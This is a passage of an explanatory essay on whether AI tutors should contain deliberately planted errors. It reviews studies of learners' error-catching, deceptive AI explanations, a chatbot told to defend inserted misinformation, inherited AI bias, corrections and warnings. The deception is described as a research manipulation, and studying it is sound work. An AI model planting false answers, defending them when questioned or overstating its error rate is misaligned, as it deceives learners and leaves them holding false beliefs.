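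| What the characters said | More confused | Less confused | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 27% | 57% | 47% |
| Woman right, man wrong | 65% | 53% | 59% |
| Man right, woman wrong | 60% | 47% | 53% |
| Both wrong | 22% | 50% | 34% |

Among the more confused participants, contradictions seem to have raised the success rate from 27% to 60% or 65%. But the 27% appears to be three people out of 11, and this group was probably struggling anyway, since they ended up confused even though both characters had told them the truth. A fairer comparison might be with the people who heard two correct opinions and understood them, 57% of whom found the flaw. The people who were productively confused did three to eight points better than that, which is too small a difference to mean much in a sample this small. Across all participants, the four types of discussion didn't differ significantly.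 On a harder test, where the new studies also differed in structure, confusion made no significant difference.

The bottom row should worry a designer most. A student alone with a chatbot that plants an error is in much the same position as someone listening to two characters who agree on something false, because nobody offers the right answer. Those listeners did worst, and confusion didn't help them. The benefit, if there is one, came from hearing a true claim and a false claim side by side and having to choose. A tutor could offer that choice without endorsing the false claim.

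In Lehman and Graesser's version, everyone, including the people who heard two wrong opinions, read an explanatory text near the end of each discussion, before taking the test. The researchers corrected all the false information once the tests were over.

One experiment from the same group comes closer to a flawed chatbot, because it used a single tutor that lied. Lehman describes how students picked out the flaw in a study and the tutor said "correct" or "incorrect" regardless of their answer. Students who were right but were told they were wrong became more confused. On a difficult transfer test, students who had been confused by false feedback did best. This experiment also gave people an explanatory text. Lehman's earlier thesis, *Promoting Learning by Inducing and Scaffolding Cognitive Disequilibrium and Confusion*, adds that the benefit appeared only "under certain conditions". Lehman,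 D'Mello and Graesser found that false feedback helped only students with high ability and drive, and only when they were confused.

Confusion is useful to students who can work their way out of it, but some can't because they lack the knowledge or motivation. Lehman reports that not everyone in the dissertation's experiments managed it, and looked for ways to help those who didn't. The dissertation also includes a study of expert human tutors, who most often responded to a confused student with direct instruction. A chatbot that plants an error and waits for the student to notice it is doing something that good tutors apparently don't do.

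### Worked examples with mistakes in them

A more familiar way to teach with errors is the erroneous example, a step-by-step solution with a wrong step that students have to find, explain or fix. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combines 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem solving.

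Whether incorrect examples help seems to depend a lot on the student. *The impact of incorrect examples on learning fractions* reports a field experiment with 195 sixth-graders in which reflecting on incorrect examples taught children more about which methods don't work than reflecting on correct ones did. But only the advanced children got better at fractions as a result. Children who started out knowing little learned more from correct examples. Tsovaltzi (2009) describes a similar result from Große and Renkl, who found that incorrect examples helped only learners with strong prior knowledge, and only on problems quite unlike the ones they had studied.

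Beginners can do better if they see right and wrong solutions together. In *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024), students with little prior knowledge learned more from a mixture than from either kind alone. Similarly, in the Memphis experiments, a true claim next to a false one did better than two false ones. However, plain problem solving with corrective feedback worked as well as the mixture. This weakens the case for planting errors, since an accurate tutor can already give corrective feedback.

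There is also some evidence against the idea that confusion itself helps students learn. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* found that erroneous examples made students more confused and frustrated, but that students who were more confused and frustrated got lower test scores. Erroneous examples may help despite the confusion they cause. Or weaker students may simply get more confused, a possibility that also makes Lehman and Graesser's results hard to interpret.

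The findings are most consistent on what must accompany an error. The 2025 meta-analysis highlights how teachers design the activities in which students explain the errors. A summary of a separate review, the University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning*, recommends pairing each error with a prompt such as "Why is this step wrong?" or with feedback that explains it. It also recommends not overwhelming novices.

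Students given an erroneous example are normally told to find the mistake. A student who sees the same wrong step in a chatbot's answer, without being told to look for it, may just copy it. So this research supports a tutor that says "one of these six steps is wrong, find it" much better than one that is wrong one time in six without saying so. Dr. K's lectures were in between, because his students knew there was a lie but not where.

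Which error the student sees also matters. People who write erroneous examples generally choose mistakes that students make, so that finding the error corrects a misconception. A language model's natural errors may not match any misconception. Switching off a model's reasoning would give students more errors, but there's no reason to expect those errors to be useful. Someone probably has to choose the errors if they are to teach the subject.

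### Learning to check an AI

Many proponents care less about teaching the subject matter than about making students less gullible about AI. The obvious measure is the share of AI errors students catch before and after the teaching. Studies of planted errors have so far measured other things.

Ozturk and colleagues ran workshops where children built chatbots, and the software secretly made a child's chatbot give wrong answers until the child wrote better instructions. The children answered a questionnaire about their attitudes before and after. Their self-rated awareness of "hallucinations", the false statements that AIs make up, rose by 0.5 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. They also felt much more confident that they could build a trustworthy chatbot.

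We can learn little from these gains about the effect of the planted errors. Only the middle and high school students filled in the questionnaire, at most 39 of the 115 participants, and there was no comparison group. The same sessions also taught children about hallucinations directly, and the software had one button for checking facts and another for comparing two models. The questionnaire included the statement "I can identify when a chatbot provides a hallucinated (made-up) answer". We would expect any child who paid attention to agree with this more strongly after the workshop, whether or not they could actually identify hallucinations.

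The interviews suggest that at least one child learned something doubtful. A middle schooler whose chatbot had started "hallucinating a lot" added a rule telling it to always double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". The rule may well have helped, because the software stopped planting errors once it rated the instructions as specific enough. But the child had probably turned off an artificial fault and thought they had fixed a real one. Ozturk and colleagues list clear instructions among the things that children think make a chatbot trustworthy, and their own software rewarded that belief.

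In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) looked at what children do when an AI goes wrong, rather than asking them about it. The study seems to cover the 76 youngest children from the same project, aged seven to nine, who built talking versions of their own toys. Teachers could make the toy give factual errors in selected replies. When a toy behaved unexpectedly, the children typically corrected it, kept going and tested it again. Few went back to change its settings.

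That's encouraging, since a sceptical user should correct and retest. But "not as expected" covers a toy that breaks character as well as one that gets a fact wrong. A seven-year-old knows his own stuffed rabbit better than anyone and will notice at once if it forgets its name, but he may miss a mistake about the moon.

Other projects have shown children an AI's real errors rather than planted ones. Kientz, Yip and colleagues built the game AI Puzzlers out of visual puzzles, partly because spotting mistakes in text is harder and requires knowledge of the subject. In the game, children can see at a glance that the AI has filled in a pattern wrongly. According to the University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025), the AI's explanation was often inaccurate even when its solution was right. Children could give the AI hints, and learned to replace vague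 ones ("like a doughnut") with precise ones ("a white space surrounded by blue squares").

Real errors get rarer as models improve, so a teacher who wanted to use the game for long might have to keep an old model running, which would make it a deliberately flawed AI.

*ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes a method that takes less work and may remain usable for longer. The researcher found factual questions that ChatGPT got wrong and had pupils ask it the same questions. The pupils then looked up the right answers, and finally searched for errors on topics they chose themselves. They knew the answers could be wrong, and they corrected each error within minutes. The method needs only a handful of questions that the current model gets wrong, rather than a steady supply of errors.

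### Does a dose of AI failure work like a vaccine?

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) offers the most developed argument for having people experience an AI's errors instead of just hearing about them. It draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. McGuire thought that people could build resistance to persuasion as they do to disease, by facing a weakened attack on their beliefs and working out how to refute it. For this to work, people have to feel that their belief is vulnerable and practise the counterarguments.

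The theory has worked well against misinformation. In the largest test Komissarov cites, about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos demonstrating manipulation techniques such as scapegoating, and viewers became better at recognising those techniques.

Komissarov thinks that learners go through three phases with AI. They start out impressed and accept its answers, then one of its failures hurts them, and finally they learn when to trust it. The central claim is that instruction can't replace the painful phase, so students who have only heard about hallucinations will be less resistant to them than students who have fallen for one.

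The evidence for this is thin, as Komissarov acknowledges. It comes from a programming course with 57 students, no control group and no validated measure of trust before or after. Two stories illustrate the cycle, and in each a student drew a sensible lesson from an error that nobody had planted. One student let an AI design a whole application, watched it fail in a live demonstration and called the experience "humiliating". Afterwards, the student took over designing the structure and tested the AI's code. The AI lavishly praised another student's statistical analysis, in which a classmate immediately found a basic error. That student began asking the AI what was wrong with a piece of work before asking whether it was good.

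I think the inoculation analogy counts against hidden errors. A vaccine contains a weakened germ, and McGuire's treatments paired the attack with its refutation. An error in a chatbot's fluent, confident answer is at full strength, and a student who doesn't notice it gets no refutation and is simply misled. To fit the theory, a tutor would have to make its errors fairly easy to catch and reveal any that students missed. Komissarov also notes that McGuire's method protected beliefs people already held, whereas judging when to trust an AI is a new skill. He adds that protection against misinformation starts to fade after about 13 days without a booster. If the same is true here, one week of planted errors at the start of term wouldn't protect students much by the final exam.

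*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the claim that instruction is not enough. The researchers gave 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why they fail. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of the suggestions secretly left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

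| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a bad suggestion | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good suggestion | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a bad suggestion | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better. This looks more like discernment than the general suspicion that seemed to follow He and colleagues' training with hotel reviews. The evidence is weaker for choosing questions than for judging answers, because the workshop's effects on good and bad suggested questions could differ by chance.

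The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not individual pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also went beyond instruction. Pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers, predicted whether a question would get a good answer, and then tried it. Komissarov could fairly say that this gave them a small dose of failure. But it was done openly in two hours, with a teacher in the room, and nobody planted false answers.

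## What happens to the errors that users do not catch?

A student who catches a planted error may learn from it, but if she misses it, she may come away believing something false that her tutor's makers put there. Missed errors are the main drawback of making an AI less accurate, and their number depends on the share of errors that students catch.

Suppose a user asks 100 questions of an AI that is 80% accurate, so 20 of the answers are wrong. If she catches 30% of the errors, she misses 14. If she catches 90%, she misses 2.

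Lowering the AI's accuracy gives a user more errors to learn from, but if her catch rate stays the same, the number she misses rises in proportion. In 100 answers at 60% accuracy, a user who catches 30% of the errors catches 12 and misses 28. If missing an error does as much harm as catching one does good, planting errors helps only if she catches more than half of them, however accurate the AI is. If a miss does three times as much harm as a catch does good, she has to catch more than three-quarters.

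People may catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, as they did in Wolfe's visual searches, so a less accurate AI could be the better choice. But *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes an AI teaching assistant, accepts that a student might learn to think critically by catching a tutor's mistake. The assistant's makers still decided to minimise errors because they thought most false feedback was undesirable.

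### How many errors do learners catch?

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Tiffany Li, Yifan Song and two colleagues measured what happens to the errors that users do not catch. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about whatever the learner was studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems with the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus by using it.

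Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66%. At a 15% catch rate, the student with the 80% accurate AI would miss 17 of its 20 errors.

People don't report every error they notice, so the true catch rate may be higher than the reported one. In another experiment, described below, 17 of 36 students admitted noticing mistakes without reporting them. But Li's learners probably didn't catch most of the errors, because their practice scores fell by half. They had the chatbot available while they practised, so those scores are closer to combined accuracy than to unaided performance.

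Some students catch a far larger share of errors than Li's learners did. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions written by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time. They had all taken or were taking a relevant course, and their only task was to judge the solutions, whereas Li's learners had to look for errors while trying to learn statistics.

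The engineering students also rejected 21% of the correct solutions. Someone who judged 100 answers from an 80% accurate AI at these rates would catch about 18 of the 20 errors, but would also throw out about 17 of the 80 correct answers. A high catch rate can therefore come partly from general suspicion. (With only four questions and half the solutions wrong, the study can't show how suspicious students would be of an AI that is usually right.)

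### Why beginners tend to miss more

Many of Li's learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew. That is reasonable when revising a familiar topic, but a beginner may know nothing that conflicts with a wrong reply, or may have a misconception that agrees with it. Some learners also accepted answers without checking because they were new to the topic and thought the chatbot knew better.

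In the maths trial reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. In Dratsch's experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. A teaching AI is mostly for people who don't yet know the subject, so its users are often badly placed to catch its errors.

The catch rate alone doesn't show which users are harmed most. In the statistics study, people with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, but practice scores fell most among women and among people who knew little about statistics. Li suggests using chatbots only after students have been introduced to a concept, such as when they are preparing for a test. That would make planted errors safer, but it would also rule out using such errors in much of what a tutor does.

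Stronger students don't always catch more errors, however. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) studied students on an introductory programming course who explained in plain English what pieces of code did. An automatic grader marked their answers right or wrong and always showed model answers. The researchers made it mark two questions right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote. Shortly afterwards, the students answered slightly altered versions of the questions without feedback, so the study tested unaided performance, but only in the short term.

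Some students did this as an online survey, and others talked an interviewer through their thinking. These are the researchers' estimates of how often students got the altered question right:

| Student's first answer | Grader's mark | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 37% | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | 16% | 29% |
| Right | Right | 67% | 67% |
| Right | Wrong | 36% | 62% |

When the grader marked a wrong answer as right, students recognised their mistake only about 20% of the time in the survey and 37% in the interviews. Many skipped or skimmed the model answers once they saw that they had been marked right. Others read them and decided that their own answer was similar enough. Students failed the altered question 91 times after being wrongly marked right, and in 55 of those cases they repeated their original mistake or made a worse one.

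In the survey, weaker students recognised about 28% of these mistakes and stronger students about 18%. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers. Weaker students were also somewhat better at recognising when the grader had marked a correct answer wrong, so they weren't just assuming that they had failed. Doubting your own work may help you notice when an AI wrongly approves it, but it doesn't help you judge a new fact about a subject you don't know.

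The experiment supports the earlier guess that students notice fewer errors from a tutor that misses their mistakes than from one that marks correct work wrong. Interviewed students recognised 32% of the mistakes that the grader had missed, but stood by 78% of the correct answers that it had marked wrong. Marking correct answers wrong also did no significant harm to students' later answers, perhaps because explaining their thinking made them work through the problem. A tutor designed to make marking errors should probably mark some correct work wrong, ask the student to defend it, and never approve a real mistake.

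Errors may even do less harm when they are too frequent to miss. In the trial from *When LLMs Hallucinate*, 252 learners worked on 12 maths problems and received either no feedback or feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Compared with learners who got no feedback, those whose feedback was always right or always wrong gained significantly more, but those whose feedback was wrong half the time did not. The researchers suggest that learners who got only wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder, and these learners did spend more time and report more confusion.

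The difference between the group given half-wrong feedback and the group whose feedback was always wrong could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that half-wrong feedback is worse. The tests before and after also used identical questions. But if the pattern is real, a designer can't assume that harm grows steadily with the number of errors. A student may cope better with a tutor she has learned to disbelieve than with one that is right just often enough for her to trust it.

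### A good reason makes a wrong answer more harmful

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and a good reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then told them each headline was true or false, and they could change their rating. The AI's verdicts were sometimes deliberately wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

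Adding a false reason to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. In both cases, the reason made the effect of the wrong verdict more than 40% larger.

False explanations also changed people's ratings 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest explanations did. This difference may be less alarming than it sounds, because honest explanations would often have confirmed what people already believed, while false explanations of well-known facts gave them more room to change their ratings. The comparison between verdicts with and without reasons is better evidence, because the verdicts were equally wrong in both groups.

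Danry and colleagues found that the logic of an explanation mattered too. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be true and the conclusion still false. For example, a tutor might tell a student that 91 is prime because it is odd. This is invalid because some odd numbers, such as 9, are not prime. The tutor could instead say that 91 is prime because no whole number from 2 to 9 divides it. That argument is valid, since any two-digit number that passes this test is prime, but the premise is false because 91 is 7 × 13. A student can reject the first argument by reasoning alone, but she has to do the division to reject the second.

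People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the reason was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines that the AI called false, the reason's validity made no significant difference. People who did well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were not significantly better at resisting false explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a topic were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation.

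These were snap judgements about headlines, and nobody was trying to learn a subject. Still, the results suggest that a fluent and valid reason makes a planted error harder to catch and more harmful if missed. A designer would do better to plant a step that doesn't follow than a false fact inside a sound argument. Keeping the answer short should also help. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners caught more errors involving logical fallacies when the chatbot wrote less, although they didn't consult other sources more often.

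Students who suspect an error may ask the chatbot about it, and then its reply matters as much as the original mistake. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chatbot with misinformation inserted in three everyday tasks: ranking equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a science article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's hidden instructions contained a wrong ranking, 11 false details about the article and 20 about the trip, such as wrong admission prices. They also required the chatbot to justify its errors. For example, it might say that matches are crucial on the moon because there is so little oxygen, when the lack of oxygen makes them useless.

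Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and compared people who kept many of the errors with people who kept few. On the trip task, people who kept many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept few did so one to three times a minute and edited some of what they pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot, and some said they already had a rough answer in mind.

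On the survival task, some of the people who relied most on the chatbot paused and asked it a question, then accepted its ranking anyway. They had come close to catching an error, but the chatbot talked them out of it. The 15-minute limit and the instructions to use the chatbot probably encouraged this. Even so, a tutor with planted errors shouldn't defend them when a student asks. It could admit the error at once, or ask the student to work out whether she or the tutor is right.

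If a teaching AI admits every deliberate error when asked, a student could conclude that asking "are you sure?" is a reliable way to check an AI. But an AI that has made an unintended error may well answer yes.

### People can keep making the AI's mistakes

A wrong answer in a student's notes affects one question, but she might also learn a wrong rule and keep applying it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments in which people decided whether tissue samples, shown as pictures of dots in two colours, had a fictional disease. More dots of one colour meant that the disease was present. Some people saw a diagnosis for each picture, supposedly from an AI.

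Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* reports experiments with about 200 participants each. Most of the AI's diagnoses were right, but when a picture's two colours were nearly balanced, the researchers had the AI consistently miss the disease for some participants and raise false alarms for others. Participants then made the same kind of mistake when they diagnosed new pictures without the AI. The task was easy enough that people who had never seen the AI's suggestions did it well.

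This comes closer to a test of teaching than most experiments with decision aids, because it measured what people did on their own, and the AI had in effect taught them its errors. In one of the experiments, 80% of the participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes, so knowing that an AI is fallible didn't reliably stop people from absorbing its bias. A trial of a flawed tutor therefore needs to record which errors students catch, as well as whether they noticed any.

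The result also complicates the idea of planting errors in a pattern so that students can work out where the AI is weak, because a pattern is easier to absorb. A student who misses an occasional dropped minus sign gets one wrong answer, but if the tutor always adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, she may learn to do that herself.

Sorting dots is much simpler than learning mechanics, and a student who has a textbook, a teacher and an exam to pass will see plenty of evidence against a false rule. But *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also reports that people who repeatedly used biased AI became more biased on several kinds of task. A follow-up to the dot experiments, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that warning people about possible AI errors reduced the effect.

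### Does correcting an error undo the harm?

Someone who plants errors knows where they are and can correct every one that a student misses. This isn't possible with a model that is just weak, because nobody has a list of its mistakes. If the student with the 30% catch rate receives corrections for the 14 errors she missed, and 80% of them work, she is left with about three false beliefs, nearly as few as if she had caught 90% of the errors herself.

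Whether 80% is realistic depends on what happens after people accept a correction. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many people still relied on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. The effect was smaller when the reports gave another cause, such as arson, instead of only retracting the first one.

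A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections don't entirely remove the influence of misinformation, although the remaining effect was small on average. The lesson from the warehouse fire for a tutor is that "my last answer was wrong" is a poor correction. The student needs the right answer and the reason for it to replace the error.

Research on factual questions is more encouraging. In 2001, Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe found that when people learned the right answers to questions they had got wrong, they were more likely to fix the errors they had been most confident about. Perhaps the surprise made them pay attention. A student who fully believed a planted error might therefore remember its correction especially well.

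But the correction may not last. In a study published in 2011, Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh tested people again a week later. People were still more likely to correct errors they had made confidently, but those who had forgotten the right answer were also more likely to repeat an error if they had been confident in it. A correction could look successful at the end of a lesson and fail by the exam, so a trial should test users on the planted errors again after at least a week.

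Wrong feedback can also slow later learning. Li and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people learned nothing while their feedback was inaccurate and didn't start learning as soon as it became accurate. If the same happens with a tutor, correcting each false statement wouldn't recover all the lost time.

The correction also has to reach the student and tell her what to stop believing. After the headline experiment, Danry and colleagues told participants that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive, but this didn't identify which beliefs to give up. In the programming study, interviewers reviewed every question with the students and explained whether their answers were right. Survey participants got this information by email within a week, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee anyone would engage with it. Students who use a tutor at home are more like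 the survey participants, and some will close the window before any correction appears.

Students do not reliably catch errors themselves, even when they have the means to check. Li's statistics learners had a textbook and the internet and still missed most of the errors. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, a study of 15 people, many participants still believed two deliberately false medical statements from ChatGPT even though they had search results to check them against.

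Correcting an error may fix one belief without making the student better at spotting the next error. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found this when people discussed misinformation with an AI. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), which covered three countries, found that a chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

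A tutor might help more by briefly withholding the correction. It could tell the student that one of its last five answers was wrong and ask her to find it, then explain the error if she can't. Dr. K did something similar with the lies that his class missed. The student would practice finding errors, and each one could still be corrected before the lesson ended.

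## Should users be told that the AI is wrong on purpose?

Dr. K told his students that he would lie to them. A chatbot's makers could also tell students to expect errors. Students who expect errors will look for them, which is the habit the exercise should teach, so the notice may produce much of the benefit that designers hope to get from the errors.

### What a warning changes

Nagashima and colleagues found in a Tokyo school that a warning can change behaviour even when a tutor makes no errors. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints to 252 seventh-graders while they practised systems of linear equations for a total of half an hour over two lessons. Twelve randomly chosen pupils in each of the seven classes saw a message that "Maddox can make mistakes" and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a message asking them to read it carefully.

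The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others (p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many mistakes they made or how long they took. It is odd that pupils who had just learned that Maddox might be wrong asked it for more help. They may have wanted a second hint to check the first, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. A test of what they had learned might have helped to explain this, but many pupils missed it because classes were cancelled. Only the warned pupils were told to think critically, so the mention of mistakes may not be the only cause of the extra requests.

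*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested reminders on a tutor that did make mistakes. In a 2024 bonus assignment on databases, 199 computer science students in Canada used a tutor running on GPT-4. For a randomly chosen group, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check it. Students first answered a hard question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor often explained the question badly, and students lost an average of a tenth of the available marks by revising. Their confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

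Of the students who saw the reminders, 42% never changed their first answer, compared with 36% of the rest. Based on the published percentages, students who saw reminders made about 1.0 changes on average and the others made about 1.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues conclude only that reminders "may" reduce over-reliance. Making fewer changes was wise here because the tutor was bad at this question, but students who became equally wary of a good tutor would lose marks.

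Some of the students also read the tutor's full hidden instructions before they started. This had no significant effect on their marks or on how much they revised, but their confidence rose less.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports the most discouraging result. In this randomised trial, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct. Students who saw the standard warning ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.") changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who didn't see it.

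The title overstates the evidence. Students rarely followed the AI's advice, so a warning could do little to make them follow it less. The estimate is also so imprecise that the warning could have halved the odds of students changing their diagnosis or more than doubled them. Every case contained signs of both diseases, so the trial couldn't show whether the warning helped students reject bad advice in particular. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059), which hints that the warning made them think.

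Warnings did better in a follow-up to the dot experiments, where people had absorbed an AI's mistakes and repeated them on their own. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify 60 tissue samples with a biased AI and then 25 more without it. In the first of three experiments, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another read that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and acquiring the AI's bias. (Vicente and Matute also describe earlier work by Kim and Song in which both wordings made people less likely to accept an AI's advice, with no difference between them.)

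In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias people acquired. The third experiment added a group that classified all the samples without the AI. The warning gave people with the AI some protection, but they still made more errors than this group.

These warnings may have worked better than the one in the medical trial because people could see for themselves which colour had more dots. A warning can prompt someone to check, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to check well.

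### A notice works best when people expect too much

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group, and some participants in each group knew its accuracy.

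| AI's accuracy | People didn't know it | People knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Did worse than on their own | Avoided the loss |
| 40% | No significant change | No improvement |
| 60% | Did better than on their own | Did better than on their own |

Knowing the advisers' accuracy made people rely less on the two poor advisers but didn't change how much they relied on the best one. The researchers also asked people what accuracy they had expected. The best adviser roughly met expectations and the other two fell short, so disclosure affected reliance only when an adviser was less accurate than people had expected.

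If an adviser is 20% accurate on questions with three options, a student can easily decide to distrust its answers, because random guessing would be right 33% of the time. An 80% accurate tutor is harder to use, because she should believe most of its answers but can't tell from the accuracy figure which ones to doubt.

The usual warnings that an AI can make mistakes have little effect, probably in part because they tell most people nothing new. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 and found that 70% already thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. The respondents disliked general warnings and preferred guidance on checking results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiments on warnings and concludes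 that general ones had the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where an AI tends to fail looked more promising. It also describes one study in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less likely to believe particular falsehoods.

### Four different notices

"Telling users" could mean any of four things, which affect perceived accuracy in different ways:

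| What users learn | Example | Likely effect on perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are possible | "This tutor can make mistakes" | Little, since most people know already |
| Errors are deliberate | "This tutor will sometimes mislead you on purpose" | Lower, but people have to guess by how much |
| How frequent errors are | "One answer in five is wrong" | Closer to the truth, whether higher or lower |
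| Which answers were wrong | "Answers 6, 12, 15 and 18 were wrong" | Closer to the truth, but only afterwards |

The third notice can sometimes replace a cut in accuracy. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that checking is worth a student's time only if the tutor is less than 90% accurate. If she thinks the tutor is 95% accurate but it's really 85%, telling her the true figure gives her a reason to check without adding any errors. But if the tutor is 97% accurate, she has no reason to check once she knows the true figure. The tutor's makers would then have to make it less accurate, overstate its error rate or find another way to get her to think.

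Overstating the tutor's error rate would give a student more reason to check its answers, but it would also deceive her. If she believed that her 97% accurate tutor was only 85% accurate, she would have as much reason to check as a student whose tutor really was that bad. If each of them caught 30% of the errors, she would miss about two errors in every 100 answers, and the other student would miss ten or eleven. The notice would probably also lose its effect as she checked answer after answer and found nothing wrong, whereas the Tokyo warning only had to work for half an hour.

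Planted errors could serve just to keep an honest warning believable. Dr. K had kept his promise to include a lie in every earlier lecture, so his students spent a weekend searching one that contained none. A tutor might likewise need to make only occasional errors, as long as students found out about them.

Telling users the AI's true accuracy can also make them check its answers less. The people who judged hotel reviews in the experiment by He and colleagues badly underrated their AI, so telling them its true accuracy might have improved their combined accuracy with it. A teacher who wanted them to practise checking might prefer not to tell them, but that is a bad reason to withhold the figure.

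The wording of the notice matters too. If a student is told that exactly four of 20 answers are wrong, she can stop checking once she thinks she has found four. The student in the 20-question example rejected three answers, two of them correct. With that notice, she would have known to look for a fourth error, but she would have thought only one was left when there were three. Telling her instead that each answer has a one in five chance of being wrong gives her a reason to keep checking to the end.

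None of the experiments above tested telling users that the errors are deliberate, and the effects of doing so are harder to predict. Such a notice could keep an obvious planted error from making the tutor look incompetent. It should also lead students to check even the easy questions, because the AI's makers can plant an error anywhere, while its natural errors tend to cluster on particular questions.

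Telling students that the tutor is wrong on purpose may teach them the wrong lesson about other AIs. They might assume that a chatbot is safe to believe if nobody has tampered with it. A designer who wants students to be sceptical of AI in general should probably add that ordinary chatbots make mistakes like these by accident, and show some real ones.

Of the four notices, a student learns how good she is at checking only from the one that reveals the wrong answers afterwards. The student in the 20-question example already estimated the AI's accuracy almost correctly, so the reveal would barely change her opinion of it. But she would learn that she had caught only one of the four errors, which might do more to make her check carefully next time than any statement about the AI's accuracy.

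### Is an announced error still a lie?

On a common definition, to lie is to say something you believe is false in order to make somebody believe it. Defenders of announced errors can argue that these don't count as lies, because the tutor's makers want the student to catch the false statement, not believe it, and she knows to expect errors.

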